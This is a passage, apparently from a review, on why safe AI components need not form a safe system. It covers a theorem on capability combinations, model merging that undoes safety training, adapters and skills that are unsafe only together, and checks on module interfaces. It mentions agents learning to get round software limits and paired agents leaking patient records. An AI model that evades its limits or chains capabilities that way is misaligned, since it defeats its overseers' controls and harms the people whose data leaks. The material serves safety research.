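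*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that developers will move towards integrated agents unless they are deliberately held back, and says this shift has already begun. Developers increasingly train agents on the results of long tasks with tools, so the model learns when to stop, what to remember and how to recover. Rules in the surrounding software used to determine these things. The interface may look the same from outside even as less depends on it. Software can still limit what such an agent can do, but the agent may learn to get around those limits if that raises its score.

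## Do safe modules make a safe system?

A developer can check every module in a system, find each one safe, and still end up with an unsafe system. Suppose a hospital uses two AI agents. One can read patient records but can't send anything outside the hospital. The other can email anyone but can't open the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can if the first can pass text to the second.

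### The smallest unsafe pair

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turned this kind of case into a theorem. Let a stand for reading records, b for sending email and f for the forbidden result, a leaked record. One rule connects them: {a, b} → f, which means that anyone with both a and b can bring about f. The *closure* of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything the set can reach by applying the rules:

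cl({a}) = {a}

cl({b}) = {b}

cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}

A set is safe if its closure doesn't contain f. The first two sets are safe but their union isn't, which proves that combining safe sets doesn't always give a safe set. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. His contribution is to apply the mathematics to AI agents.

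Developers often map a system's capabilities as a graph, in which an arrow from a to f means that a alone is enough for f. Such a graph can't describe the hospital correctly. An arrow from a to f would wrongly mark the first agent as dangerous by itself, and an arrow from b to f would do the same for the second. With neither arrow, the pair would wrongly look safe. Someone could add a point for "a and b together", but only after realising that this combination matters. Spera instead uses a *hypergraph*, in which one arrow can start from several capabilities.

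Testing the agents in pairs wouldn't be enough either. If sending email also required a password that only a third agent had, every pair would pass and the three together would fail.

The theorem shows that checks on components can't guarantee a safe system, but it doesn't show how often those checks fail in practice. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6 per cent included a step that needed several capabilities at once. These were ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, and none was a safety incident. An automated rule identified many of them. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method. He hasn't yet reported the replication he planned on two other benchmarks.

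The theorem also assumes that adding a capability never removes another. Under that assumption, every part of a safe system must be safe. But a guardrail removes capabilities, so an agent that would be dangerous alone may be safe with one. A developer who reuses the agent elsewhere therefore can't rely on the original system's safety record.

### Merging with a less safe model

Unlike the hospital's two agents, a merged model has no separate parts to restrain. Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that popular merging methods can spread one model's misalignment to the merged model. This can happen while scores on ordinary tasks barely change, as Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*. They also cite the 2024 study as evidence that safe models can merge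 into an unsafe one. This overstates the study, whose main finding concerns merges that include a misaligned model.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged only two models at a time, a base model and the version its developers had trained to follow instructions and behave safely. They wanted to make the trained version less overconfident. The table shows their safety results for a 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 model and a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. Safer models score higher on the toxicity test and lower on the hazardous knowledge test.

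| Share given to the tuned model | Gemma: toxicity test | Gemma: hazardous knowledge | Qwen: toxicity test | Qwen: hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Safety fell much faster than the mixing proportions would suggest. Giving the base model a one-tenth share removed about two-thirds of Gemma's gain on the toxicity test and all of Qwen's. The loss would have been hard to detect from other tests, since at the same setting the Gemma mixture followed instructions almost as well as the tuned model (76.2 per cent against 77.1) and did slightly better on a hard exam.

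The merge hardly changed the model's hazardous knowledge, probably because safety tuning had removed little of it. Gemma's score was almost the same before and after tuning. The tuning had changed what the model did with its knowledge, and the merge mostly undid that change.

Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk to the world, since anyone can already download the base model. Their results don't quite support the stronger claim that a merged model is always at least as safe as its base, because Qwen's merged versions scored up to 2.5 points worse on toxicity, though that gap is small enough to be noise. But the relevant comparison for a hospital is with the tuned model it would otherwise have used, which is much safer than the merged one.

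Hammoud and colleagues included a misaligned model among the parts, whereas Hu and colleagues diluted a model's safety training with an earlier version of itself. Neither study is an example of Spera's theorem, which requires every part to be safe at the start.

### Merging that tries to preserve safety

The same arithmetic can also restore safety. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) starts with models that became less safe when fine-tuned on harmless material. It mixes a LoRA adapter trained on safe responses to harmful requests into the fine-tuned adapter, but only in layers where fine-tuning seems to have damaged safety.

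To find those layers, they use the task vector from safety training (the safety-trained weights minus the base model's) as a safety direction for each layer. They then calculate how much of the fine-tuning change lies along it:

ρ = cos(change, projection of the change onto the safety direction)

Suppose a layer has two weights and its safety direction is (1, 0). A change of (3, 4) has length 5 and a projection of length 3, so ρ is 0.6. A change of (4, 3) gives 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the method would leave the second change alone and replace the first with a weighted average of itself and the safe adapter's change. A change of (−4, 3) also scores 0.8, although it moves the first weight the opposite way, because ρ measures how closely a change lies along the safety direction, not whether it strengthens or reverses safety.

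It still worked well in the experiments. The table shows the results after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Another AI model judged the responses to harmful requests, and the harmful-answer columns give the percentage it judged unsafe.

| Model | Maths score: original | Fine-tuned | SafeMERGE | Harmful answers: original | Fine-tuned | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 |
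| Llama 3.1 | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2 | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 |

Three of the four models were safer than before fine-tuning, and all four kept nearly all of their gains in mathematics or improved on them. Choosing layers by the size of the change instead of its direction worked much worse. It lowered Llama 3.1's mathematics score to 42.1 and left its rate of harmful answers at 17.4 per cent.

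SafeMERGE repairs one fine-tuned model. Roy and colleagues tested the harder case of combining a safety-trained model with less safe specialist models. Their method, AlignMerge, penalises changes to the weights that most affect safety, and adds a further penalty if the merged model's overall safety score falls below a chosen minimum. For example, if the starting model scores 0.90 and the minimum is 95 per cent of that (0.855), a merged model that scores 0.84 gets the extra penalty but one that scores 0.87 does not.

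On Llama 3, the safety-trained model gave toxic responses 6.1 per cent of the time, and the two specialists about 25 per cent. A plain average of the weights gave 22.7 per cent. SafeMERGE reduced this to 11.8 per cent, MergeAlign to 10.5 per cent and AlignMerge to 8.3 per cent, while AlignMerge's reasoning score stayed close to the specialists'. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues introduced MergeAlign in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*. It mixes a specialist's weight changes with those from safety training. Roy and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, so the lead of their method, AlignMerge, needs independent confirmation. There is better support for the general finding that merging methods designed to preserve safety do much better than those that ignore it.

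None of these methods guarantees a safe result. Song and Zheng also point out that anyone with the weights can reverse the process by subtracting the changes that safety training made.

### Adapters and skills

*Colluding LoRA* (2026) found that adapters that are harmless alone can make a model unsafe when combined. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) reports the same for agent skills.

It remains unclear how common the problem is. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) scanned pairs of individually safe skills for risky combinations, then checked a sample of the warnings. It estimates that 18.2 per cent of the warnings were genuine, or about 14,000 in one public registry. That is a share of the flagged pairs, not of all pairs, and a genuine warning indicates a possible risk rather than actual harm. When the researchers kept a request the same and changed only the installed skills, the model was most likely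 to comply with no skills installed. Checking only the skills therefore leaves out the model, which determines whether the agent uses the abilities the skills give it.

### Checking parts under stated assumptions

Testing every combination of a large set of modules is impractical. Four modules that can each be on or off, as in GRAM, have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, while twenty have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. At one minute per test, testing every combination would take 16 minutes for four modules and about two years for twenty.

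One solution is to limit which modules may run together. If no more than three of the twenty can be active at once, there are only 1,351 combinations, which would take less than a day to test. WeAct allows only one adapter at a time. Spera proposes listing the smallest unsafe sets of capabilities in advance. Before a group of agents starts work, a program checks whether their combined capabilities include any set on the list. In the hospital, it would find {a, b} and stop the two agents from working together.

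This check is fast once the list exists, but making the list can be very slow for a large system and requires knowing the rules that connect capabilities to harms. That is feasible for software tools with fixed permissions. A language model's abilities are much harder to list, and its developers may not know all of them.

Narrow interfaces help because they limit what one module can do to another. If the delivery robot's planner accepts only one of 40 room numbers, a tester can try every input, which would be impossible if the planner accepted free text. A module that receives text could also treat information as an instruction. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) argues that checks on individual skills miss this, because one skill's output may be harmless until another skill treats it as permission to act. Checks therefore have to cover the hand-off between skills as well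 as the skills themselves.

Software engineers have a method for this called *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which Spera cites from work in the 1980s. Engineers specify what each module assumes about the others and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. If the first module's guarantee satisfies the second module's assumption, they can rely on the second module's guarantee without testing the pair from scratch.

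For example, the hospital's map might guarantee corridor lengths in metres with errors below 5 per cent. The planner might assume lengths in metres with errors below 10 per cent and guarantee that the robot will stop before every wall. The hospital could then install a new map with errors of up to 8 per cent without rechecking the planner. If another map measured distance in turns of a different robot's wheels, comparing its guarantee with the planner's assumption would reveal the mismatch in units before the robot hit anything, even if the map was perfectly accurate.

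Spera objects that this method checks a fixed arrangement against requirements chosen in advance, and that in his example neither agent breaks its guarantee. The second point is true if each agent guarantees only that it won't leak records by itself. The record-reading agent could instead guarantee to pass records only to modules that can't send them outside. The pair would then fail the check, but someone would have had to anticipate the leak.

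Trained networks add a difficulty because their guarantees usually come from tests on samples. A model that refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests in a test may do worse when another module rewrites the requests or divides a task into innocent-looking pieces. The assumption would therefore have to describe the kinds of input the test covered. An adapter's statement could also specify that no other adapter may be active, so users would at least know that nobody had tested it with others.

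Tests of the whole system are still necessary, because results for separate parts or conditions don't always add up. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested agents built on 16 models with four kinds of hazard in their surroundings, including instructions from people with no authority over the task. The reductions in pass rate from each hazard alone added up to 67.3 percentage points. All four together reduced it by only 38.2 points, but also caused failures that none had caused alone. These hazards weren't modules, but adding up the results of separate module tests could likewise overstate the combined effect and miss failures that occur only in combination.

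*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) adapts another method from software analysis, using graphs to look for unsafe chains of skills that each pass inspection alone. Such chains are harder to find in agents than in ordinary programs, where the code usually specifies which function calls which. An agent's model chooses its next skill as it works, so the links depend on the task and on what has happened so far. An analyst can either include every link the model might make, which produces many false alarms, or include only the likely ones and risk missing a harmful chain.
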